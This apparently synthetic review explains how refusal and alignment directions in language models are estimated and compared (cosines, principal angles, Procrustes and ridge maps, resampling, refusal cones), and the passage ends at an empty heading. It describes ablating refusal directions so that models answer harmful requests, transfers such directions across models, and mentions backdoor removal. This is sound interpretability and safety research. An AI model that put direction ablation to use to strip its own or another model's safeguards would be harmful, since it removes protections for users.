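# How stable are the directions that alignment training puts into a language model?

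## What an alignment direction is and how two of them are compared

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* continues documents fluently but has no particular habit of answering questions or refusing to help with a crime. *Post-training* adds those habits. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers with the better one marked, or reinforcement learning, which trains on scores. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the example answers, and reinforcement learning as maximising the expected reward of the model's own answers. Alignment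 training is the part of post-training that aims at helpful and safe behaviour, and much of the work on its internal effects concerns one behaviour it produces, the refusal of harmful requests.

Post-training changes billions of a model's weights, which in turn changes its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each output. Researchers often summarise these changes with very few directions, such as one vector for refusal or a handful of vectors for all the changes to a weight matrix. Such a summary might describe what alignment training does in general, or it might be specific to one set of prompts or one training run. To find out which, we need to define when two directions count as the same and estimate how similar two unrelated directions would be by chance.

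### Directions in activations

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector of *d* numbers for every token of its input, where *d* is typically a few thousand. The vector starts as the token's input embedding, and each attention and feed-forward block takes it as input and adds its output to it. The view of this vector as a running sum, called the *residual stream*, goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the value of the vector at a given layer, and a direction is a unit vector in the same *d*-dimensional space.

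The commonest recipe for finding one is to subtract averages. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions and computed

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)},$$

where $\mu_i^{(l)}$ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions at layer *l* and token position *i*, and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ is the mean on the harmless ones. The length of *r* says how far apart the two means lie. Dividing by that length leaves the *refusal direction* $\hat r$. There is one candidate for every pair of layer and position, so "the" refusal direction of a model already involves a choice among perhaps a hundred vectors.

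The projection $\hat r \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along the direction $\hat r$. Steering adds a multiple of $\hat r$ to the activations to test whether the direction produces the behaviour. Ablation removes the component along $\hat r$, replacing $x$ with $x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$, to test whether the behaviour depends on the direction.

Subtracting means is not the only way to get a direction out of two sets of activations. If activations scatter widely along some axis within each class, a classifier does better to discount that axis. The Fisher discriminant does this by multiplying the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, joined the two recipes into one family,

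$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

which approaches the mean difference as λ grows and leans ever more on the covariance as λ shrinks. They scored the members of the family twice in three instruction-tuned models: as probes, by how well the projection separates the two classes, and as steering vectors, by how much they change behaviour at a strength that disturbs unrelated text by a fixed amount. For truthfulness and sentiment the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the models. Steering favoured directions nearer the mean difference, and the pattern held at 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So two papers can each report a "truthfulness direction" for one and the same model and mean vectors that point different ways, before anyone has retrained anything.

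### Directions in weights

The other place to look is the weights. Subtract the base model's weight matrix from the aligned model's and the result is the *alignment update*, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$. It is a matrix with millions of entries, and the standard way to find its main directions is the singular value decomposition,

$$\Delta_A = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes it out along $u_i$. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest, so the first *k* give the best *k*-term approximation to the update. The $u_i$ of a matrix that writes to the residual stream are directions in the same space as the refusal direction, and so are the $v_i$ of a matrix that reads from the stream, so we can compare them with the refusal direction directly.

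In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) take the span of the top *k* singular vectors as the candidate "safety subspace", though they dispute that it is specific to safety. The matrix $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto this span. They measure how much of a later update Δ falls inside the span as $\|P_k\Delta\|_F^2 / \|\Delta\|_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

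Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of training the full matrix. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, *B* with *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows, so that the update is the product *BA*. For a square matrix of width 2048 and *r* = 16, this reduces the number of trainable values from 4.2 million to 65,536. A LoRA update has at most *r* non-zero singular values by construction, so when a paper reports that some behaviour lies in a low-rank subspace, the low rank may come from the training method. The random seed also affects the update more directly than in ordinary fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) notes that the seed sets the starting values of *A* as well as the order of the data, and that *A* determines which input directions the update can respond to.

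### Four things that "stable" can mean

Given two vectors or two subspaces, one can ask four different questions, and papers that disagree about stability are often answering different ones.

- Is the estimate repeatable? Draw new prompts of the same kind, in the same model, and see whether the same direction comes back.
- Are the coordinates the same? Put the vectors from two models side by side, number by number.
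- Are they the same after a rotation or a linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's?
- Does the direction have the same effect on behaviour when someone adds it or removes it?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the method of comparison. It covers twelve models, made from three pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each. The estimates were repeatable: directions from two separate halves of the instructions gave projections of prompts that correlated at 0.993 to 0.999, after the usual correction for halving the sample. The directions had similar coordinates in models trained from the same base model, with a mean cosine of 0.947, but did not match across pretraining runs, where the mean was −0.021. Yet when a rotation was used to map another run's direction into a model's coordinates,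 ablating it raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 90% as much, on average, as ablating the model's own direction. Without the rotation, ablating the other run's direction had essentially no effect.

The answer to the third question did not determine the answer to the fourth either, so geometric and behavioural agreement need separate tests. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to any of the model's own candidates had 90% to 120% of the native effect, while in three others, directions with a cosine above 0.9 had 59% to 79%. The native direction already removes nearly all refusal, and a direction with a cosine of 0.5 can reach the same limit. This ceiling may explain part of the result, but it does not explain why the well-aligned directions did worse.

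### Cosines, principal angles and overlap

The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is $\cos(a,b) = a\cdot b/(\|a\|\|b\|)$. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal, and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, so a model's current direction can have a cosine of 1 with its earlier one even if the model's harmful and harmless means have moved close together.

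The cosine between unrelated directions is close to zero, and how close depends on the model's width, *d*. The squares of a random unit vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.022 at *d* = 2048. At that width, a cosine of 0.2 is nine standard deviations from zero, though it would count as weak in most of statistics.

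In high dimensions, no single angle fully describes how two subspaces lie relative to each other (*Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces*, 2019). A full description takes a list of *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace runs out. In practice, the angles are usually computed with a singular value decomposition. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The number of zero angles equals the number of dimensions that the subspaces share.

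Averaging the squared cosines gives the *subspace overlap*,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)} = \frac{1}{\min(k_1,k_2)}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

with $k_1$ and $k_2$ the dimensions of the two subspaces. It runs from 0 to 1. Two random subspaces have an expected $\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2$ of $k_1k_2/d$, since the matrix has $k_1k_2$ entries and each is the cosine of two random directions, so the overlap to expect by chance is max($k_1$, $k_2$)/*d*.

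*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), a mathematical text on combining sensors, gives a small example of why that baseline matters. In three dimensions, one plane has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, √3/2). The matrix $Q_1^\top Q_2$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/2, so the principal angles are 0°, because the planes share a line, and 60°.

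The two planes have an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. In three dimensions this is slightly below chance, the overlap expected of unrelated planes, which is 2/3 (0.667). Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share at least a line, so one of the angles between them is zero, and here the other is a little wider than average. In 2048 dimensions, chance falls to 2/2048, about 0.001, and the same overlap is more than six hundred times chance. Whether 0.625 is a large overlap therefore depends on the dimension of the space.

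The baseline also grows with the size of the subspaces. A single direction that lies inside a 500-dimensional subspace has an overlap of 1 with it, but at width 2048 a random direction would have an overlap of 0.24. If *k* equals *d*, each subspace is the whole space, so the overlap is always 1.

Papers use different conventions, which changes the reported figures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would turn the 0.625 above into 0.75. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the fraction of a direction's length that lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace, for which the chance level is $\sqrt{k/d}$. It finds values of 3.0 to 3.9 times chance in some models. Squaring both the fraction and the chance level would give 9 to 15 times chance.

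An average can also hide a single large angle that matters. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared the weight updates of models fine-tuned on clean data with those of models whose training data carried a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a chosen output. Among the top five directions, most angles were under 30° and one was over 70°. If four angles were 20° and one were 75°, the overlap would be 0.72, which most readers would take as broad agreement. But when Yang and colleagues removed the divergent direction, the backdoor's success rate fell to zero. The full list of angles is therefore more useful than the overlap whenever the behaviour in question could depend on a single direction.

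### The same function in different coordinates

All the measures so far assume that the two models use the same coordinates. Models fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same coordinates, and there is no obvious reason why moderate fine-tuning would scramble them. The assumption is less safe for separately pretrained models, which have no common starting point.

The reason is a symmetry of the architecture. Suppose a block computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where σ is the nonlinearity, and let *Q* be any rotation. If we replace *x* by *Qx*, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$, the input to σ is unchanged because $Q^\top Q = I$, and the output is the old output rotated by *Q*. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) works through this argument. RMSNorm, the normalisation in most recent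 models, commutes with rotations once its scale factors are absorbed into the next weight matrix, and models with the older LayerNorm can be rewritten into that form. However, *ARO* (2026) points out that the same *Q* must be applied to the embeddings, every layer and the output head.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance in trained transformers. It tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately during training. Although this makes some coordinates unusual, it gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in two separate runs.

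Two models that behave identically can have refusal directions with a cosine of 0. In a toy example, model A has two-dimensional activations and refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. Two harmful prompts land at (3, 2) and (3, 0), and two harmless ones at (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the refusal direction is (2, 0), or (1, 0) at unit length. Model B is model A with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that every point (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*), and it refuses whenever the second coordinate exceeds 2. It treats every prompt exactly as A does. Its harmful and harmless means are (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), so its refusal direction at unit length is (0, 1), and the cosine between the two models' directions is 0. Ablating A's direction in B would erase only the first coordinate, so B's refusals would not change. Someone who relied on these two results would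 wrongly conclude that the models refuse by unrelated mechanisms.

There are two ways out. One is to compare something that does not depend on coordinates, such as how the prompts relate to each other. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose, does so. Put the activations of *n* prompts into the rows of a matrix *X* for one model and *Y* for the other, and subtract the column means. Then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are tables of similarities between every pair of prompts, and

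$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}} .$$

The two models may have different widths, and a rotation of either one leaves the result alone. For the toy models CKA is 1.

CKA summarizes all directions at once, so a high value is weak evidence about any particular one. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) rewrites CKA as a sum of overlaps between directions, each weighted by how much the activations vary along them, so the directions with the largest variance contribute most. Suppose twenty equally strong directions carry 99% of the variance and the refusal direction carries the last 1%. Two models that agree perfectly on the twenty and not at all on refusal have a CKA of 0.998. CKA can also understate similarity. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites work showing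 that it is sensitive to shifts of a subset of the data points.

The other way out is to find the rotation. The *orthogonal Procrustes problem* takes paired activations of two models on the same prompts, centred, in matrices *A* and *B*, and looks for the orthogonal matrix *R* that minimises $\|B - AR^\top\|_F^2$. *Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the solution, due to Schönemann in 1966: compute the singular value decomposition $B^\top A = U\Sigma V^\top$ and set $R = UV^\top$. (Reflections are allowed, though most papers just say "rotation".)

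In the toy case, the centred points of A are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The product $B^\top A$ is four times the 90-degree rotation, so *R* is that rotation. It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises the cosine between the two directions from 0 to 1.

Procrustes needs paired examples. In its plain form it also needs models of equal width, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) observes, although a variant for unequal widths acts as a rotation on a matched subspace only. A poor fit may mean either that the models differ or that the relation between them involves stretching or bending that a rotation cannot express.

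### Ridge maps, and agreement that comes from the map

The usual remedy for a relation with stretching in it is a general linear map, fitted by ridge regression. It minimises

$$\sum_i \|Wa_i - b_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2 ,$$

over prompts *i*, where the second term holds the entries of *W* down. Nothing obliges *W* to keep lengths or angles, and the two models may have any widths.

A direction can pass through such a map in two ways. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from A to B. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so applying A's probe to model B requires translating B's activations back into A's space, which amounts to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the *reverse* map. The two procedures give the same vector if the map is a rotation, but not if it is a ridge map. Across three models, Sadeghi and Becker found that probes for truthfulness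 and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance accuracy, and that in 11 of 12 pairings the mean difference kept less of its steering effect than the probe kept of its accuracy. Nine of the twelve pairings were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed beforehand, so this is only a tendency.

A linear map can make directions match perfectly even when the source has nothing to do with the target. Suppose the target model has width 2048, there are 512 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the source is just 2048 random numbers for each prompt. Because there are fewer prompts than dimensions, the random vectors are linearly independent, and there is a linear map that sends each one exactly onto the target's activation for the same prompt. Linear maps send averages to averages, so this map also sends the difference between the harmful and harmless random means onto the target's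 own refusal direction. The cosine is 1, and steering the target with the mapped vector works perfectly because it is the target's own vector, but all of the agreement came from the map. Kornblith and colleagues proved a related general result: no similarity measure that is unaffected by every invertible linear map can give meaningful results when the width exceeds the number of data points.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, raise this objection to earlier transfer experiments and instead use a rotation, which they say "has no freedom to synthesize a direction". That slightly overstates the case, because some rotation can carry any unit vector to any other. If there are few prompts and the contrast between harmful and harmless dominates the target's activations, the best-fitting rotation will bring even the random source's meaningless difference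 close to the target's refusal direction. Fitting one rotation to many prompts helps prevent this, but the more important safeguard is to define the direction on prompts that were not used in the fit. With separate prompts, the random source fails under either kind of map, because its new random numbers are unrelated to the old ones. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) separates its inputs in this way, fitting each rotation on one subset and computing its scores on the rest.

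A rotation cannot stretch or shrink coordinates, however many prompts it is fitted on. Suppose the harmful-minus-harmless difference is (10, 1) in the source model and (1, 10) in the target, because the target's two coordinates are the source's multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. A linear map can learn those two factors from any neutral text, and it gives a cosine of 1. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated in that text, a rotation fitted on it leaves both axes where they are, and the cosine is 0.20. Both numbers are correct, because the source contains what is needed to reconstruct the target's direction, but only as a minor component of its own. Agreement after a linear map therefore shows that one model's direction can be recovered from the other, while agreement after a rotation also shows that the direction is similarly prominent in both.

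In the best available comparison between real models, restricting the map to a rotation weakened steering less than one might expect. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed for each of many words the direction that most raises a model's tendency to output that word, then mapped these directions between base models of different families. On words not used to fit the maps, a rotation kept 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. These were word directions in base models, so the result doesn't show how well a rotation would map refusal directions.

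A closer fit does not guarantee better transfer either. Across 30 pairs of models, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) added a single scale factor to a Procrustes rotation, which raised the share of the target's variance that the map explained from 0.23 to 0.41. The transferred probes' performance stayed at 0.891, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because multiplying every score by a constant does not change their order.

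For the behavioural question the natural measure is a ratio. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, define *recovery* as

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where *E* is a behavioural outcome such as the refusal rate, with the carried direction, with the target's own direction, and with no intervention ($E_0$). Their controls are as useful as the formula: a random direction, a random direction orthogonal to the target's own, and a random source direction sent through the same map. Since the last of these has been through the map as well, it exposes a map that produces refusal from whatever one feeds it. A recovery below 1 has its own ambiguity, because the result depends partly on whether the prompts used for the fit cover the region where the direction operates.

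Another control fits the map on mismatched pairs, in which the source and target activations come from different prompts. When Bosco and Srinivasan refitted their rotation this way, the performance of the transported harm probe fell from 1.00 to 0.33, below chance. In the twelve-model study in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a mismatched map produced 4% of the native effect on average, compared with 90% for a correctly paired one.

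### Why the textbook baselines are too low

The values $1/\sqrt d$ and max($k_1$, $k_2$)/*d* apply to directions drawn uniformly from the whole space. Activations, however, vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most, so any vector computed from them, including a difference of means, is biased toward those few directions. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* gives a two-dimensional example in which two independent sources of error have the same covariance, with variance 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. Their dominant directions coincide, so the principal angle is 0°, although neither source carries any information about the other.

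For two independent vectors drawn with covariance Σ, the cosine has a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, which reduces to $1/\sqrt d$ when the variance is equal in all $d$ directions. If ten of 2048 directions share half the variance equally and the other half is spread over the rest, the standard deviation rises from 0.022 to about 0.16, the same as for equal variance in 40 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 between two refusal directions is then about 1.3 standard deviations from zero, whereas it would be nine if the variance were equal in all directions.

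Overlaps between subspaces are inflated in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces in a model of width 5120, where the overlap expected by chance is 4/5120, or 0.00078. The subspaces for the model's "persona", estimated separately in several subject areas, overlapped by 0.513, which is 657 times chance. Subspaces for writing style overlapped by 0.801 and those for topic by 0.455. All three overlaps are more than 500 times chance, so the figure of 657 doesn't show that persona is unusually stable. A permutation test, which reshuffles the labels many times and recomputes the difference, gave evidence that persona subspaces overlap more than topic subspaces (*p* = 0.0017), but not that they overlap more than style subspaces (*p* = 0.99).

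So the baseline has to come from data that share the unevenness but lack the relation being tested, and different choices can give very different baselines. Murphy and Brostow report a CKA of 0.78 between the word directions of different model families in late layers. Shuffling the word labels lowers it to 0.002, which rules out coincidence. Using only each model's fixed output vectors for the words, with no layers in between, already gives 0.64. This second comparison is usually more interesting, because it shows that the layers are needed to explain only a small part of the agreement.

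For claims about training, the corresponding baseline is a rerun. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated its fine-tuning with only the seed changed and used the spread of results as the null distribution. Benchmark scores varied between training runs by about twice the sampling variation that error bars normally show. The same kind of baseline works for directions. If two alignment methods give refusal directions with a cosine of 0.8, the baseline is the cosine between refusal directions from two runs of one method with different seeds. If that is also 0.8, the cosine between methods is not evidence that they differ, even though it is below 1.

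## One model, different prompts: re-estimating the refusal direction

Most research on refusal directions builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They took candidate directions at each layer and *post-instruction token*. These tokens are the fixed markers that a chat template places between the user's instruction and the reply.

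They then picked one vector per model based on its effects on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. The vector had to reduce refusals of harmful requests when ablated, cause refusals of harmless ones when added, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible. On a separate benchmark of 100 harmful instructions, ablating the chosen vector sharply reduced refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

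Arditi and colleagues used "single direction" to mean that removing one direction is enough to stop refusal and adding one is enough to cause it. This claim about control leaves open whether another direction would work as well, and whether different prompts would have produced the same vector.

### New prompts of the same kind

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested the second possibility by resampling. They sorted prompts by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it, and built a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful requests and 8,048 answered benign ones. They then recomputed the direction from each of 100 small samples with 32 prompts per class. They repeated the comparison with other references and with a "benign-refusal" direction, the mean of refused benign requests minus the mean of answered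 benign ones. The table gives mean cosines with each reference.

| Reference direction built from | Harmful-refusal direction | Benign-refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| The full pool | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 32 + 32 random prompts from the pool | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 32 + 32 hand-picked prompts | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| XSTest, an independent benchmark (161 + 194 prompts) | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Sampling error is enough to explain the first two figures for harmful refusals. An average over *n* prompts carries some random error in every dimension of the residual stream, and almost all of that error is orthogonal to the true difference Δ. The expected cosine between the estimate and the truth is therefore about

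$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{harmful}}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{benign}}}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

where the two Σ are the covariances within each class. A cosine of 0.96 at *n* = 32 implies a ρ of about 2.7. Two independent samples of 32 should then agree at 0.96², or 0.92, which is close to the 0.90 in the table. With the 128 prompts per class that Arditi and colleagues used, the estimate should have a cosine of 0.99 with the direction that unlimited prompts of the same kind would give.

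The XSTest row needs another explanation. That reference uses far more than 32 prompts, so if the prompts differed only by chance, the cosine should be about 0.95. The observed cosine is 0.70, an angle of 46 degrees. XSTest was designed to catch models that refuse too much, so its benign requests look superficially like harmful ones, unlike Alpaca's. A difference of means includes every difference between the two sets of prompts, so changing the benign prompts changes what the direction measures.

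A refusal direction can partly reflect trivial differences between the harmful and harmless prompts used to estimate it. Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, one of the benchmarks used to estimate the original refusal directions, all end with a full stop, while Alpaca's instructions usually do not. A classifier that uses only punctuation separates the two sets almost perfectly.

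Very few prompts are enough to estimate a refusal direction if their style is uniform. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, used a refusal direction to score fine-tuned variants of a model, and checked how much it depended on their choice of prompts. They wrote five sets, each with 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, and computed a direction from each set in Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over layers 22 to 30, the ten pairs of directions had a mean cosine of 0.94, with a range from 0.89 to 0.97. Prompts also aligned almost as well with the other sets' directions (0.287) as with their own set's (0.298). But the team wrote all five sets to the same plan, so the test covers much less variety than a switch to XSTest does. It also compares only the directions' geometry, not their effects on behaviour.

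### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those that presuppose a body, depend on a missing attachment, or have no determinate answer. Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of eleven categories. Six concerned safety or professional boundaries, four covered requests like these, and one used XSTest's harmless but dangerous-looking prompts. Directions computed from repeated samples of the same category had cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Some of this agreement comes from overlap between samples. The hate-speech category, for example, has only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. Directions from different categories mostly had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety categories clustered together.

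A cosine near 0.5 can arise without any shared refusal mechanism, because all the directions except the one for the XSTest category start from the same pool of benign prompts. Two category means and the benign mean form a triangle, and the angle between the two directions is the angle at the benign corner. If the three means are equally far apart, that angle is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5. Unrelated subjects would give a similar result with no refusals involved. For example, the directions from cooking questions to law questions and from cooking questions to algebra questions would also have a cosine of about 0.5. The typical values reported by Joad and colleagues therefore show that the categories are about as far from each other as they are from benign prompts, but they are weak evidence either for or against a common refusal direction.

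In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of refusal its own control, so the two directions did not share a baseline. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one prompt that is unanswerable because it concerns something fictional or unsupported, one that is improper because it concerns something real and sensitive, and a minimal edit of each that the model should answer. The edited prompts are the controls, and subtracting them removes most of the effect of topic and wording. In three chat models and three further-trained variants, the two refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79.

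These figures come from the layer where the two directions agree best, so they somewhat overstate the agreement. Even so, they are better evidence of a common component than Joad and colleagues' cosines, because unrelated differences with separate controls have no built-in reason to agree. Son and colleagues add that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along the line halfway between the two, but this follows from the cosine. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.70 always have 92% of their length along that line, and even two orthogonal vectors have 71%.

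### One effect from many directions

Although the eleven directions point at different angles, Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of them had much the same effect. As the steering strength rose, the models refused more of both harmful and benign requests. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Steering Gemma 2 9B along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies that it was only an AI and could not act in the world, while steering it along a safety direction produced replies that the request was harmful or illegal.

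A simple model shows how the directions for different categories can differ and still all produce refusal. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a common part *c*, which triggers refusal, and a part of its own, which affects the wording, and that the categories' own parts are orthogonal to each other. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, each direction has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with *c*. Steering along any of them then pushes the language model toward refusal 71% as strongly as steering along *c*, and a modest increase in steering strength makes up the difference.

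Some of the agreement is also a ceiling effect. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues highlight, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, it refused between 38% and 82% of benign requests, depending on the direction. So the directions produce a similar trade-off, but some cause more refusals than others at the same strength.

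Ablation distinguishes the directions better. In the simple model, ablating one category's direction removes only half of the common part *c* (0.71²), which may be too little to stop a refusal. Averaging all eleven directions largely cancels the parts specific to each category, so ablating the average removes 92% of *c*. The measured results follow the same pattern. On a shared pool of prompts that the models had refused, ablating a single category's direction removed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B, 14% to 39% in Llama 3 8B and 1% to 74% in Qwen 7B. Ablating a direction computed from prompts of all eleven categories removed 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively.

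Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction makes refusals collapse on two of the safety benchmarks, as one would expect from Arditi and colleagues' results. Yet in the common pool, where about 65% of the prompts are content-policy prompts, ablating that direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. These results are hard to reconcile, so although the advantage of the mixed direction looks real, its size is uncertain.

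To examine the common part in more detail, Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rates rose most from answered benign prompts to refused harmful ones. In each of the three layers they examined, 878 to 893 features were on all eleven lists. The shared benign pool must account for some of this overlap, as it does for the cosines. But steering with a few of the top features also increased refusals, and random sets of features had much weaker effects.

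### Cones, and probes that disagree

Mean differences find only directions that stand out in the activations. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it on harmless requests changed almost nothing. Then they extended the search from one vector to a set of orthogonal vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$, requiring that every combination

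$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

should have the same effects. Because the coefficients cannot be negative, the combinations fill a cone and not a whole subspace. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found such cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became markedly less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and within the Qwen 2.5 family the larger models supported wider cones.

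This result contradicts the idea that only one direction controls refusal, but it is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough. It also means that we should expect less agreement between two directions that both control refusal. The edges of a cone are orthogonal, and two directions drawn at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of only about 0.70.

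A model can have several refusal directions without having several separate refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean-difference direction. When they ablated it, the activations also became less aligned with the mean-difference direction in later layers, because the network's nonlinear layers connect the two. They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that came close to passing this test and affected refusal far more than random vectors did. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one.

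The main reservation is that Wollschläger and colleagues trained every new direction to reproduce the effects of the ordinary mean-difference direction. They generated the target refusals by steering with that direction and the target answers by ablating it. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The method may therefore understate the variety of mechanisms, and the model may use fewer of these directions on ordinary prompts than the results suggest.

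Linear probes can also produce multiple directions. A probe starts from random weights and is trained to separate harmful from harmless activations, and its final weight vector serves as the direction. In one small experiment, probes that differed only in their random seed ended up with distinct directions. The experimenter attributed this mainly to the data, about 120 examples mostly on cybersecurity, and suggested overfitting or different local minima. The result therefore adds less evidence for a cone than it first seemed to.

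The first suggestion is more plausible, since the usual loss for a one-layer probe has no separate local minima. Each training step adds some combination of the training activations to the weights, so 120 examples can move the weights in at most 120 dimensions, while a residual stream may have 4,096. Unless training includes a penalty that shrinks the weights, the part of the random starting vector outside those dimensions never changes. That part has no effect on the training prompts, so two probes can score them all identically and still have a low cosine. The disagreement then comes from the fitting procedure and is not evidence about the model. A difference of means avoids this problem because it has no random seed.

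### The same requests in other languages

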